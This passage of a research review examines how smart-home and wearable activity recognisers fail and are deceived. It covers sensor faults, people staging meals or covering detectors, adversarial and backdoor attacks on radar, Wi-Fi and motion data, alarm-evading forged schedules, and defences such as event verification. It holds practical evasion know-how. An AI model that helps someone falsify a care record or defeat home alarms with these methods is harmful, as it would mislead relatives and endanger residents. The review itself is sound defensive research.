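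In a second test, the researchers moved the sensors on the floor plan by random distances with a variance of up to 30. At the largest variance, a sensor typically moved about 5.5 units along each axis of a picture 256 units wide, or 2% of its width. Accuracy on Milan didn't fall. The test covers small errors in the floor plan. It doesn't cover a detector carried from the living room to the bedroom, which would also record different movements.

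Apart from those in the last column of the table, the tests draw both training and test activities at random from the whole recording. If a contact failed halfway through, the training data would include examples from after the failure, and the recogniser could learn to manage without it. A deployed recogniser gets no such examples before a sensor fails, and the random division hides this larger problem.

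When CARE is trained only on earlier data, its accuracy falls by about 12 percentage points on Milan, 16 on Cairo and 5 on Kyoto7, far more than in any of the corruption tests. It still beats DeepCASAS, whose bidirectional version reaches 75.7%, 68.7% and 55.1%. Zhao and colleagues did not combine the time-ordered split with sensor faults. Doing so would better test how the recogniser performs in a working home, where new failures and changed habits occur together.

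### Scattered gaps and lost groups of channels

*Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data*, mentioned earlier, compares the two kinds of loss. Its data come from body-worn motion sensors, not ambient sensors. The Opportunity dataset in the table has 113 channels from 19 sensor units. The scores are average F1 with every activity weighted equally, and the damaged conditions use a missing ratio of 30%.

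| Model | Complete data | Scattered readings missing | Axes of movement missing | Whole sensor units missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepConvLSTM | 83.6% | 82.1% | 76.6% | 77.8% |
| BRITS | 90.2% | 89.3% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| MCSTN | 93.7% | 93.4% | 90.3% | 90.3% |

DeepConvLSTM combines convolutional and recurrent layers, BRITS fills the gaps before a classifier labels the data, and MCSTN is the study's own model. Performance fell more for all three when groups of channels were missing than when gaps were scattered. MCSTN lost 0.3 points with scattered gaps and 3.4 with missing axes or units. All three were trained on the same kinds of simulated failure as in the tests, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference.

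Scattered gaps are easy to tolerate in this dataset because each sensor takes 30 readings a second, so the readings just before and after a missing one are almost the same. An event-driven contact sensor in a smart home may send only two events during breakfast, so even scattered losses could make recognition much less accurate.

The study also provides evidence that training with realistic failures helps. When the researchers removed the simulated failures from MCSTN's training, its average score on damaged data fell from 91.7% to 88.2%, and its score on complete data fell by about one point. Training with failures therefore did not make the model worse when all the sensors worked, although masking data could have done so.

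MCSTN also receives a mask, a second set of inputs that marks each reading as present or missing. Without it, a missing value looks the same as a real reading of zero. Removing the mask lowered performance by 8.4 points when one type of sensor, such as the gyroscopes, was missing at some positions on the body, but by only 0.1 when whole units were missing. The researchers suggest that a completely absent unit already leaves a distinctive pattern.

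*ActivityNarrated* (Ray, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-based system for wearables that also tells the model which sensors are present. The system converts movement data from any subset of up to 15 body positions into tokens. It gives these to a small language model with a line of text listing the positions and the duration, and the model writes a description of the activity. The paper's benchmark includes tests with missing sensors, so a model has to handle equipment that varies between recordings.

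The log of an event-driven home isn't enough to produce such a mask. A wearable sensor should send a reading every thirtieth of a second, so a failure shows as soon as one doesn't arrive. A fridge contact sensor logs nothing both when it is dead and when nobody has opened the fridge, so the mask has to come from a failure detector. The association rules in Aruba took 2 to 7 hours to isolate dead sensors, even in the group they isolated fastest. During those hours, the mask would mark a dead sensor as working, and the recogniser would treat the lack of events as evidence that nothing had triggered it.

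## People who stage a false activity

A failure detector can't expose a staged activity, because every sensor is working. People can also hide a real activity by avoiding a sensor, covering it or unplugging it.

### Who might do it and why

The table separates behaviour that people have described to researchers from behaviour that is plausible but undocumented in homes with sensors.

| Person | Action | Motive | Status |
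|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Changes routines so that no alert goes out | To avoid calls to relatives or a hospital stay | Documented in interviews |
| Resident | Keeps an unwanted device running | To reassure relatives | Documented in interviews |
| Resident | Unplugs a device or withholds its data | Comfort, privacy, not wanting to worry relatives | Documented in interviews |
| Resident | Acts out meals or bedtimes | To conceal illness or memory loss | Fear of detection documented, staging hypothetical |
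| Paid carer | Opens the fridge and cupboards but makes no meal | To claim pay for work not done | Hypothetical |
| Visitor or child | Covers or triggers a sensor | Privacy, or access to a forbidden device | Hypothetical |
| Intruder | Covers a motion detector | To avoid an alarm | Hypothetical |

The most detailed evidence about residents comes from a housing complex for older people in China. Detels, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiating autonomy and safety*, followed 21 residents aged 75 to 87 for more than a year after technicians installed equipment such as smart mattresses, infrared fall sensors and smoke detectors. Some residents unplugged the mattress after its false alarms woke their children. Some cooked on lower heat to avoid setting off the smoke detector, and one household moved the detector away from the kitchen. Several kept using devices they didn't find useful because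 the data reassured their relatives. One father liked his children to see that he had slept well, while another participant, who had insomnia, didn't want the family to see any sleep data.

These residents influenced what their families could see, but the published interviews include no case of anyone faking a meal or a night's sleep. The researchers had no access to the sensor logs, so they couldn't check whether the changed routines showed up in the data.

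The closest documented case to a staged activity involves falls. *Factors influencing technology use among low-income older adults* describes a study by Berridge, which found that some residents who had fallen moved around on the floor so that the monitoring system would not alert their families, because they wanted to avoid time in hospital. The system presumably treated the movement as a sign that nothing was wrong.

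Residents may also want to hide a slow decline. *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence*, a review of research on remote care, reports that some older adults felt that detecting cognitive decline threatened their identity and future independence. They have some reason to worry, since *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* found that activity data sometimes raised new concerns about a person's safety. A policy analysis, *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring*, repeats a warning that monitored people may "normalize" their behaviour, though this is a prediction rather than an observed case.

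Many people can avoid monitoring by refusing it. *Selling Passive Monitoring to Manage Risk in Independent Living* reports that 98% of eligible residents in six low-income apartment buildings turned down QuietCare, a system that tracks movement in the home. Staging a false activity makes more sense for someone who can't easily refuse, perhaps because relatives insist on the sensors.

The visitor, child and intruder in the table come from *SoK* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on sensors that control access to devices in the home. *SoK* assumes that guests, children, domestic workers and burglars may all want to fool a sensor. It doesn't discuss carers who fake their work, but a carer has the same access to the home as the domestic worker it describes.

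### Paying people to fool a phone

The motive for faking activity is simpler when activity earns money. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, cite a life insurer that offered a 15% discount to customers who were active for at least 15 minutes a day. They tested how easily people could deceive a phone that classified activity only as sitting or walking.

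The researchers recruited 14 healthy people aged 23 to 38 and gave each of them a phone. The experiment worked as follows:

1. The participant sat normally for five minutes and walked normally for five minutes. The researchers trained a personal classifier on these data.
2. The participant then sat while trying to make the phone detect walking, and walked while trying to make it detect sitting. The phone beeped whenever it detected the true activity, so the participant could tell at once whether a trick was working.
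3. The classifier chose a label every second for up to five minutes. If more than half of the labels were wrong, the participant earned $2 for that trial.
4. After a success, the researchers retrained the classifier with the deceptive data, and the participant tried again. The experiment ended when the participant failed or reached the limit of ten trials.

The phone measured acceleration and rotation 50 times a second. The software cut these measurements into overlapping four-second frames, computed 260 features from each frame and passed them to a random forest of 200 trees.

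To fake walking, most participants shook the phone. They moved it back and forth, drew circles with it, rotated it or copied the hand movements of a real walk. Some put it in a pocket and moved their legs or torso. To fake sitting, most walked very smoothly, while others changed their pace or used a hand to soften the phone's movement.

Four of the 14 participants never fooled the classifier. According to the paper's results section, the other ten succeeded in one to three rounds, but the abstract says that some needed five rounds of retraining. The paper does not explain the difference. Most participants fooled the first classifier more than 95% of the time, and their success fell after each retraining.

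The researchers then tested whether examples of one person's deception help to expose another's. They trained new classifiers on data from 1 to 13 people and tested them on people left out of the training data. Some classifiers were trained only on normal activity and others on both normal and deceptive activity, with the same number of training examples. The table gives their accuracy on deceptive data, where guessing would score 50%.

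| People in the training data | Trained on normal data only | Trained on normal and deceptive data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 38% | About 59% | 21 points |
| 13 | About 47% | About 84% | 37 points |

The abstract reports a rise from 38% to 84%, but this compares a classifier trained on one person's normal data with one trained on 13 people's normal and deceptive data. With 13 people in both cases, the deceptive examples add 37 points, not 46. They make little difference to accuracy on normal activity. The paper also states that the benefit of deceptive examples doesn't depend on the number of people, which is hard to reconcile with differences of 21 and 37 points.

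Training the classifier on deceptive examples from more people helped with only one of the two deceptions. It recognised 41.3% of the walking that participants disguised as sitting when the examples came from one person, and 88.8% when they came from 13. For sitting disguised as walking, the figures were 75.8% and 75.2%. Somebody who sat on a sofa and shook the phone for an hour would therefore still get credit for about 15 minutes of walking, enough for the insurer's discount if its tracker made the same errors.

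The 84% also doesn't measure how well the final classifier would resist new attempts, because the researchers tested it on recordings of people trying to fool their own personal classifiers, not the final one. Participants might have found a way around it if they had tried to fool it directly, with the beeps to guide them. One failed trial ended the experiment, whereas a person at home could keep practising for months.

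### Handing the tracker to somebody else

Saeb and his co-authors assumed that participants carried the phone themselves. In *Anti-Cheating* (2014), Alshurafa, Eastwood and colleagues had already studied patients who didn't. They distinguished "self-inflicted" cheating, in which a patient shakes an activity monitor by hand, from "impersonator" cheating, in which the patient gives it to someone else who exercises instead.

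They developed a classifier for each kind and tested both on Wanda, a remote monitoring system used in a study of 90 African American women at risk of cardiovascular disease. The first classifier separated cheating from walking, running, driving and playing video games, with an accuracy above 90% and an AUC of 0.99. The second used each patient's earlier data to learn how she moved and distinguish her from an impersonator. Its average accuracy was also above 90%, with an average AUC of 0.94.

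These scores are high, but Saeb and colleagues note that the study did not test whether people could still cheat after the classifier had learned from their cheating. They also describe two earlier attempts, one of which used a neural network to separate shaking from walking but was not cross-validated. The other, for a soccer video game, measured the intensity of each movement to prevent players from succeeding with small, low-effort imitations.

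Someone can impersonate a resident of a smart home without being handed anything, because the fridge's contact sensor records the same event whoever opens the door. One possible defence is to identify people by how they handle household objects. *BeeHIVE* (2022) tested such a system on four cupboards, a drawer, a mini oven, a microwave and a coffee machine. Two groups of six people tried to imitate another participant's movements. One group watched in person and tried the same day, while the other could study videos from several angles overnight.

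This kind of test checks who used the microwave, not why. It might expose a carer who opens the cupboards in place of the resident, but it would not expose a resident who opens them herself and makes no meal, because she really is the resident.

### What non-experts can do to home sensors

No published controlled study appears to have had people try to deceive an activity recogniser that uses ambient sensors. As a partial substitute, He et al. rated how easily people could fool many kinds of home sensor. From ten years of conference papers and from commercial products, they compiled 94 pairs of a sensor and something it should detect, such as a motion detector and an empty room. They based their ratings on published research, product manuals and team discussion, not laboratory tests, and acknowledge that other researchers might dispute some ratings.

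They conclude that people without technical training can:

- hold a photo of somebody's face up to a camera, or play a recording of somebody's voice to a microphone
- carry another person's phone, if the system uses the phone to identify its owner
- cover a motion detector with paper, or drown out a microphone with loud music
- turn a sensor away, move it or unplug it.

They rate 64 of the 94 pairs (68%) as vulnerable to someone blocking, jamming or moving the sensor. They found no mention of this kind of attack in the research they surveyed. It works best against rules that depend on *not* detecting something. For example, if a television is available unless the system detects a child, the child only needs to block the sensor. An activity recogniser has the same weakness whenever it treats a lack of sensor signals as evidence that nobody is there.

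Producing a false event can be just as easy. *Real-Time Human Ambulation, Activity, and Physiological Monitoring* (Khusainov, Azzi and colleagues, 2013) describes a pressure mat as a switch that responds to pressures from 0.14 to 2.2 kg per square centimetre, depending on its sensitivity. A 5 kg weight resting on 25 square centimetres exerts 0.2 kg per square centimetre, enough to trigger the most sensitive mats. An infrared motion detector responds to changes in heat, so a stream of warm air can set it off. The detector is also worst at sensing people who walk straight towards it, which could help somebody avoid detection.

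He and his colleagues recommend combining different kinds of sensors. If a room has a motion detector, a pressure sensor in the floor and a microphone, someone who wants it to seem empty must block all three at about the same time.

### A staged departure and a staged dinner

Activities that involve fewer sensors are also easier to stage. In the Ulster tests, for example, the resident could trick the decision tree into detecting a departure by opening and closing the front door and staying inside, as long as the bathroom door sensor didn't fire.

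A recogniser that also considers later events is harder to deceive, because a resident who pretends to go out must then avoid triggering the sensors until the supposed return. *A Multiple Stakeholder Perspective on the Drivers and Barriers* describes a monitoring system in the Dutch city of Breda with infrared sensors at the front and back doors, by the refrigerator, and in rooms such as the living room, bathroom and bedroom. To stage a two-hour outing there, a resident would have to stay out of range the whole time and could not use the bathroom.

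Dinner is harder to fake convincingly, because in the first Kasteren home it triggered six sensors and usually took place at about 8 pm. The resident would have to open the fridge and several cupboards, spend some time in the kitchen and perhaps sit at the table, all at a plausible hour. At 3 pm, a system such as Idea, which relies heavily on the time of day, would probably label the same actions as something else.

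She might not need to trigger all six sensors, though. The redundancy that lets a recogniser identify an activity despite a dead sensor also lets it identify one that was only partly staged. In the earlier breakfast example, the label stayed the same when the chair mat registered nothing, and the calculation is the same whether the mat has failed or the resident never sat down. A recogniser with a fixed list of activities also has no label for pretending to eat.

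A resident who stages a dinner still has to walk, reach and perhaps sit down, so the record is good evidence that she can move around her kitchen, even though it falsely shows that she ate. If the system checked only which sensors had fired, a paid carer could open the same doors in under a minute. If it also checked duration, the carer would have to stay longer and would lose some of the time saved by not cooking. Physical cross-checks, such as whether the stove used power, could make staging harder, although someone able to alter the data would not need to stage anything.

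The Breda system also learns a resident's normal pattern from the first two weeks of use. If she staged regular meals during those weeks, the system would learn them as her routine. Her real habits might then trigger alerts, so she would have to keep staging meals or explain the change.

### New tricks after retraining

Saeb and his co-authors conclude that deceptive data from a few people can make activity recognition robust to deception. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested the classifier on new people without holding out any kind of trick. Most participants faked walking by shaking the phone, so the training data usually included other people's shaking. To test new tricks, researchers could leave out every attempt made with the phone in a pocket, train on the rest and then check whether the classifier recognised the pocket attempts.

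Retraining made deception harder, but the repeated trials give some evidence that it didn't immediately protect against new tricks from the same person. Some participants beat the classifier again after it had learned from their previous attempt, and the measurements from one of them show a change of strategy between trials. Saeb said in a Northwestern University press release (2016) that the system can't recognise a simpler trick, attaching the tracker to a dog.

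Retraining is likely to be less useful for ambient sensors because there is less for the classifier to learn. A shaken phone moves differently from one carried on a walk, and 260 features can capture some of that difference. A fridge contact sends the same OPEN and CLOSED events whether the resident takes out food or only opens the door for the record. The probability that a dinner was staged, given its log, is

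P(staged | log) = P(log | staged) × P(staged) / [P(log | staged) × P(staged) + P(log | real) × P(real)]

If staged and real dinners are equally likely to produce a given log, that log doesn't change the probability that a dinner was staged. For example, if 2% of dinners are staged, a dinner with that log has a 2% chance of being staged, however many examples the classifier has learned from.

A resident who stages a dinner carelessly may finish too quickly. Suppose 2% of dinners are staged, and 60% of staged dinners last less than ten minutes, compared with 5% of real ones. The chance that a short dinner was staged is then 0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or about 20%. If the system reported every short dinner, about four out of five reports would be about real dinners. This clue would also disappear once the resident learned to sit at the table longer.

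Labelled examples would also be hard to collect. In the phone experiment, the researchers knew the true activity because they had told the participants to sit or walk. In a private home, usually only the person who staged a dinner knows it was false. Volunteers could stage meals for researchers in a flat fitted with sensors, but they wouldn't have a resident's knowledge of her own routine or months to practise.

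## False readings inserted into the sensor data

Someone can forge a reading by changing the data on its way to the recogniser, without physically doing anything to trigger the sensor, such as opening the fridge. The recogniser then receives events that never happened or misses ones that did.

### Points of forgery

| Point | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
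| Physical signal | A transmitter or other source within range of the sensor | What that sensor measures, usually without precise control |
| Device | Control of a sensor's software or hardware | That sensor's readings |
| Network | A position between the sensors and the hub, and a way past any encryption | Readings from every sensor whose messages pass that position |
| Hub or server | Control of the computer that collects the data | All readings |
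| Training data | The ability to add or relabel examples before training | How the recogniser responds to later readings |

An attacker can forge a physical signal without technical skill by aiming a stream of warm air at a motion detector. The attacks in the other rows require control of equipment or data. Controlling a hub gives an attacker the widest choice of readings to falsify because every reading passes through it.

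Researchers test these attacks in digital simulations and physical demonstrations. In a simulation, they edit recorded data and run it through a recogniser to measure how easily it makes errors, but they assume the attacker already has access. In a physical demonstration, they use real equipment to alter what a sensor or network delivers. Only two of the studies below include a physical demonstration. One attacks Wi-Fi sensing, and the other runs a test in a scale model of a home.

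### Small changes to continuous readings

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually only slightly, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. For readings x and a recogniser f, the attacker looks for altered readings x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The second condition limits the size of the change. With p = ∞, for example, no single reading may change by more than ε.

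The fast gradient sign method finds such a change in one step:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, l))

Here J is the classifier's error when the correct label is l. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether raising each reading would increase or reduce that error, and the method moves every reading by ε in the direction that increases the error. The basic iterative method repeats this in smaller steps and usually lowers the classifier's accuracy more.

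Small changes to many sensor readings can together change a recogniser's label. Suppose a recogniser computes a linear score by multiplying each of the 256 radar readings in a window by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. It labels the window "lying on bed" if the total is above a threshold and "no vital signs" if it is below. Suppose the total for one window is 3 below the threshold. Changing one reading by 1.7 moves the total by only 0.017. Changing all 256 by 1.7, each in the direction that raises the total, raises it by 256 × 0.01 × 1.7, or about 4.4, which changes the label to "lying on bed".

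### Counting edits in an event log

The same limit makes little sense for a fridge contact sensor. If CLOSED is 0 and OPEN is 1, the smallest possible change is 1, so with p = ∞ the attacker can't change anything when ε is below 1 and can change every reading in the log when ε = 1. An attacker who forges binary events has to add, delete or move whole events, so the natural measure is the smallest number of edits that changes the label.

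Suppose a recogniser separates breakfast from washing up by counting events:

score = 0.25 × cupboard + 0.5 × fridge + 0.25 × stove + 1 × chair − 0.75 × sink − 2

A positive score means breakfast. The breakfast log from the start of the report has two events each from the cupboard, fridge and chair, four from the stove, and none from a motion detector at the sink, so it scores 2.5.

Deleting a chair event lowers the score by 1, more than any other edit, but there are only two to delete. Adding a sink event has the next largest effect, lowering the score by 0.75. Changing the label takes three edits, because two lower the score by at most 2. Deleting both chair events and adding one sink event brings the score to −0.25, which changes the label to washing up.

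However, the single event at the sink would leave the motion detector there ON indefinitely, as if it were stuck. Adding the matching OFF event makes the log consistent and brings the total to four edits. An attacker who could add events but not delete them would also need four edits, all at the sink.

The number of false events needed depends heavily on the recogniser. One false front door event would be enough with the decision tree from the Ulster tests. Changing when events occur has no effect on the score above, which ignores time. But if somebody moved the whole log to 8 pm, Idea might label it as dinner.

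Most published attacks alter continuous signals, so their success rates don't show how many false events an activity recognition system could tolerate in a home with door contacts and motion detectors.

### Radar

*Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks on neural networks that recognise six hand gestures, such as swiping left or giving a thumbs up, from radar frames showing distance and speed. The researchers used 2,347 recordings from nine people. They discuss forging the frames at the radar, on the way to a server or just before classification. In their experiments, they simulated the attacks digitally, editing recorded frames to try to produce a particular wrong label.

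They tested four levels of knowledge. The table gives the range of success rates across two types of network and, for the ordinary attacks, two methods.

| What the attacker has | Ordinary attacks | Padding attack |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 97–100% | 74–84% |
| The model's design and similar data | 31–79% | 51–68% |
| The model's training data but not its design | 27–35% | 28–48% |
| Only similar data and a comparable model | 18–30% | 25–41% |

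An attacker without access to the trained model prepares false frames on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the real one. Ozbulak and colleagues also limited the time for each attack, and they give this limit as the main reason for the lowest success rates.

The padding attack exploits a step in data preparation. The networks need exactly 50 frames, so the software fills up shorter recordings with a standard frame in which nothing happens. An attacker can prepare false padding in advance and leave the gesture itself untouched. The attack works best on short gestures, such as swipes, and hardly works on those that fill the 50 frames.

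*Adversarial Vulnerability in Doppler-based Human Activity Recognition*, by Yang, Zhao and Yan, covers activities closer to those in home care. The system uses two Doppler sensors, which measure movement from the change in a reflected radio signal, to tell whether somebody is lying in bed, turning over or walking, or whether there are no vital signs. The attack was also a digital simulation, and the attacker had the trained model. The table shows the effect of the basic iterative method.

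| State | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy under attack | Largest change, as a share of the signal's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vital signs | 97.3% | 11.3% | 2.1% |
| Lying on bed | 93.3% | 68.7% | 0.3% |
| Turning on bed | 91.0% | 56.0% | 1.4% |
| Walking in room | 87.2% | 31.7% | 3.3% |

According to the abstract, the attack can reduce accuracy "by as much as 85%", but that figure is the loss for the "no vital signs" state alone. If all four states have equal weight, accuracy falls from 92% to 42%, a loss of 50 percentage points.

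Yang and colleagues warn that the system could mistake a patient without vital signs for one lying safely in bed. In their data, though, "no vital signs" means an empty room. The experiment therefore shows that small changes can make an empty room look occupied. A motionless patient might produce a different signal from an empty room. The researchers also did not try to alter the signal in a real room.

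### Wi-Fi

A person moving through a room changes the way Wi-Fi signals travel from transmitter to receiver. The receiver records these changes as channel state information, and a recogniser can learn which changes go with which activity. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *IS-WARS*, showed in a physical demonstration that radio interference can disrupt this process.

In the experiment, two smartphones stood 1.5 metres apart in a 3-by-5-metre room, one sending Wi-Fi signals and the other receiving them. The attacking device used ZigBee, a low-power radio standard common in smart homes, which shares a frequency band with Wi-Fi. The attacker could observe the Wi-Fi signal but knew nothing about the recogniser's internal design. The attacker aimed to disturb the channel information while letting most Wi-Fi messages through, because a sudden loss of messages would reveal the attack.

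Ten volunteers performed five activities to train and test a neural network. The researchers also tested an ordinary ZigBee device that was not intended to cause errors.

| Condition | Wi-Fi messages received | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added ZigBee signal | 87.6% | 93% |
| Ordinary ZigBee device | 49.1% | 76% |
| Attacker | 84.1% | 53% |
| Both | 47.4% | 59% |

The attack harmed recognition more than ordinary interference did, but it hardly affected the network. A smart-home system that checked only whether the Wi-Fi was working would probably miss it. The comparison isn't exact, because the device causing the ordinary interference stayed in one place and used a fixed channel, while the attacker could adjust the interference.

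Huang and colleagues describe an accuracy of 53% as close to random guessing, but guessing among five activities would be right 20% of the time. The attacker couldn't control which wrong label the system gave. Resting was the easiest activity to disrupt, with 61% of samples mislabelled, because a still body leaves little trace in the signal and the interference looked like hand movements. For somebody monitoring an older person, a falsely detected hand wave matters less than a fall that the system labels as normal, and the experiment didn't include falls.

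### One device out of three

An attacker may control only some of the sensors. In *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022) simulated this with recordings from people who wore devices on the chest, wrist and ankle during 12 activities. The attacker could read and change only the ankle device's data, which made up 9 of the 23 channels. The attacker also had a copy of the recogniser.

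The researchers trained a program to turn ankle readings into false ones that would produce a chosen label. To do this, the program needed some idea of what the other two devices would be reporting at the same time. They tested three levels of knowledge:

- When the program had trained on the real chest and wrist data of the people under attack, more than half of the attempts succeeded even for the most difficult pair of activities.
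- When it had to rely on estimates learned from five other people, it succeeded less often.
- With estimates from only three people, success fell further. Changing "raising the arms" to "walking" still usually worked, but changing it to "jogging" mostly failed.

The ankle was a favourable choice for the attacker. A recogniser that used only the ankle device had at least 88% recall for every activity, while the lowest recall for any activity was 53% with only the wrist device and 48% with only the chest device. The study doesn't show how well an attack through the wrist or chest device would work.

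Redundancy should help in a home with ambient sensors when several of them record the same activity, because an attacker who controls one kitchen contact can't alter the events from the others. If only the front door contact records departures, an attacker who controls it can hide one by deleting its events, without knowing anything about the rest of the home.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a recogniser's training so that it works normally except when a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. For example, the training data might include many segments in which a cupboard opens three times in a row, all labelled "sleeping". The recogniser could then score well in ordinary tests but report sleep whenever that pattern occurred.

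Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, use the term more loosely. Their attacker doesn't touch the training data or the model. Instead, the attacker sends readings to an online recogniser, observes the labels and trains a generator, a small neural network that produces a different trigger δ for each input. Training minimises

L = L_B + λ‖δ‖²

where L_B is low when the recogniser gives the label that the attacker wants, and λ sets the penalty for large changes. By the usual definition, the result is an adversarial example.

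In digital simulations with data from phone motion sensors, the method produced the chosen label for 98% of inputs in one activity dataset and 97% in another. It also fooled, in 91% of tests, a system that identifies people by their walk. Random noise succeeded only 20% of the time on the first activity dataset but 67% on the second, so the recogniser for the second dataset was fragile even without a carefully designed attack.

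The method achieved high success rates with small changes only when its generator learned from the recogniser's own training data. When Chathoth and Lee trained the generator on separate data, the method still succeeded at least 95% of the time on both activity datasets, but the average change to each reading rose from less than 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.8. An attacker without the training data would therefore have to alter the readings at least as much as the random noise (0.5 on average) did, although Chathoth and Lee call the changes minimal.

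The "black-box" description, meaning that the attacker sees only the recogniser's outputs, may also understate the access the attack needs. The published training procedure calculates how the generator's errors depend on the recogniser's output, which normally requires access to the recogniser's internal calculations.

Retraining the walking-based recogniser on altered examples gave limited protection. It then classified 94% of them correctly, but when the researchers trained a new generator against the improved recogniser, 87% of the generator's attacks succeeded.

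### Forging a plausible day

A false reading may fool the recogniser but still set off an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm when data depart from normal behaviour. *SHATTER* (Haque, Ngouen and colleagues, 2023) calculates false readings that avoid such alarms. The simulated home in the paper adjusts ventilation and cooling to where people are and what they are doing. The attacker wants to waste energy, for example out of spite, and has no interest in the activity record itself.

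The detector learns how long each resident usually stays in a room after arriving at a particular time. If kitchen visits that begin around 6 pm have always lasted 10 to 30 minutes, a two-hour visit raises an alarm. SHATTER searches for a false schedule that costs as much as possible while keeping every stay within the learned limits. It also keeps the temperature and carbon dioxide readings consistent with the number of people the schedule puts in each room. A full day has too many possible schedules to search, so the software plans ten minutes at a time.

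Haque and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the rooms, the control software and the detector, and can read and alter the sensor data. They tested the method on a month of data from two homes in the ARAS dataset, each with two residents. In the table, DBSCAN and k-means are two ways to group past stays into "normal" clusters. The greedy plan always picks the most expensive room available, without looking ahead.

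| Attack plan | Detector | Energy cost, House A | Energy cost, House B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | DBSCAN | $517.51 | $307.06 |
| SHATTER | DBSCAN | $549.58 | $299.69 |
| Greedy | k-means | $513.92 | $220.37 |
| SHATTER | k-means | $745.04 | $454.61 |

House A normally cost $244.69 for the month, so SHATTER more than doubled its bill without triggering an alarm. Against the DBSCAN detector, SHATTER's planning added only $32 more than the greedy method in House A and slightly less than it in House B. Knowledge of the detector mattered more than planning, since the cost fell to $461.01 in House A and $132.95 in House B when the attacker had only half of the detector's training data.

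The k-means detector did better than the DBSCAN detector in three of four tests against older, cruder attacks, yet it let SHATTER waste far more energy. K-means puts every past stay, however unusual, into a cluster, so it accepts a wider range of stays as normal than DBSCAN, which leaves isolated stays out. A detector's score on known attacks can therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who has studied it.

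The attacker could also switch on appliances in empty rooms with voice commands that people can't hear, which added another 20% to 23% to the cost. This might also make a false activity more believable. If the forged data showed somebody cooking in the kitchen and the attacker turned on the oven, the oven's power use would match the forged data.

Restricting the attacker's access to sensors weakened the attack more than restricting access to appliances did. When the attacker controlled the readings in only two of the four zones, the extra cost from appliances in House A fell from $124.93 to $33.74. When the attacker controlled all the readings but only 3 of the 13 appliances, the extra cost was still $93.05.

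These costs come from digital simulation. The researchers also built a physical model of a home at 1/24 scale, with light bulbs giving off heat in place of people and appliances. They altered messages on its network in real time to report that both residents were cooking when one was showering and the other was napping. The controller cooled the empty kitchen, and energy use over one hour of recorded activity rose by 78%. The test confirmed that false messages can mislead a working controller. However, the researchers had given themselves full access, and the test could not show whether real residents would notice the bedroom getting warm.

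### False events that protect the resident

Residents can use the same technique to keep their activities private. Many smart homes send sensor data to an online platform that runs rules such as "if the hall detector senses motion, turn on the light". The platform could also use the data to work out when somebody sleeps, cooks or goes out. *Activity Recognition Protection for IoT Trigger-Action Platforms*, by Aghvamipanah, Amini and colleagues, proposes PTAP, a system that adds false events to prevent this.

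A trusted program, the privacy mediator, sits between the home's devices and the platform. It works as follows:

1. The mediator passes on every real event unchanged and adds false ones designed to mislead an activity recogniser.
2. The platform runs the resident's rules on all the events, because it can't tell which are false.
3. The mediator runs its own copies of the rules on the false events to find out which commands they would trigger.
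4. When the platform sends its commands, the mediator blocks those and lets the others through.

If a false event reports motion in the hall at 3 am, the platform sends a command to turn on the light, but the light stays off.

PTAP works with binary sensors as well as numeric ones. It can't delete events, so in the toy example it would have to add four at the sink. Each addition may affect several time windows, because every window contains the latest value from each sensor. One false "fridge OPEN" would remain in the data until the fridge's contact sensor reported again.

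In simulations with Orange4Home, a recording from a real smart home, the false events reduced a recogniser's accuracy from 91% to 6%. PTAP has no information about which recogniser a platform uses, so Aghvamipanah and colleagues also tested the events on two others that weren't used to design them. Accuracy fell from 93% to 4% and from 87% to 8%. The ordinary automation rules they tested still worked correctly.

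A platform that suspected PTAP could try to retrain its recogniser on data containing false events. Chathoth and Lee did this with some success until the attacker adapted. The platform would also need correct activity labels for that data, and a resident who values her privacy is unlikely to supply them.

PTAP treats every activity as sensitive and protects only the rules it can copy and run itself. If a resident's daughter used the same platform to check whether her mother had eaten breakfast, the false events would mislead her too.

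## Checking whether a reported event took place

When a hub receives "front door OPEN", it can check who sent the message, whether the door moved, and whether an open door fits the residents' habits.

### A genuine sender and a false event

Message authentication lets the hub check who sent a message. The sensor and the hub share a secret key, which the sensor uses to compute a short code from each message. If someone without the key inserts "front door OPEN" into the network, they can't produce a matching code, so the hub rejects the message. If the sensor also numbers its messages, a gap in the numbers shows that a message is missing.

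A valid code proves only that the sender holds the key. A misaligned or hacked contact sensor can send a valid code with a false event. Birnbach, Eberz and Martinovic point out in *Physical Event Verification in Smart Homes* (2019) that whoever has compromised a device controls what it reports. In *Evasion Attacks and Defenses on Smart Home Physical Event Verification* (2023), Ozmen, Song and colleagues describe "phantom devices", programs that imitate a real device with stolen credentials. Attackers can find these credentials in vulnerable apps or in files that companies have published online.

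### The traces of a door

Event verification checks a reported event against the physical effects that other sensors should detect. Opening a door changes the light and air pressure in a room, and closing it also causes vibration and noise. If the door's contact sensor reports an opening but the other sensors in the room detect no change, the report is probably false.

Peeves, the system that Birnbach and his co-authors built, learns these traces automatically. They tested it for two weeks in an office that four people were using. The room had 48 sensors for vibration, air pressure, light, sound level, power use and other quantities. The researchers recorded 2,773 events of 22 types, involving devices such as the door, a window, a fridge and a coffee machine.

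The system works as follows:

1. The contact on the door supplies the time of each real event. The software treats the remaining seconds as non-events, leaving out those close to an event.
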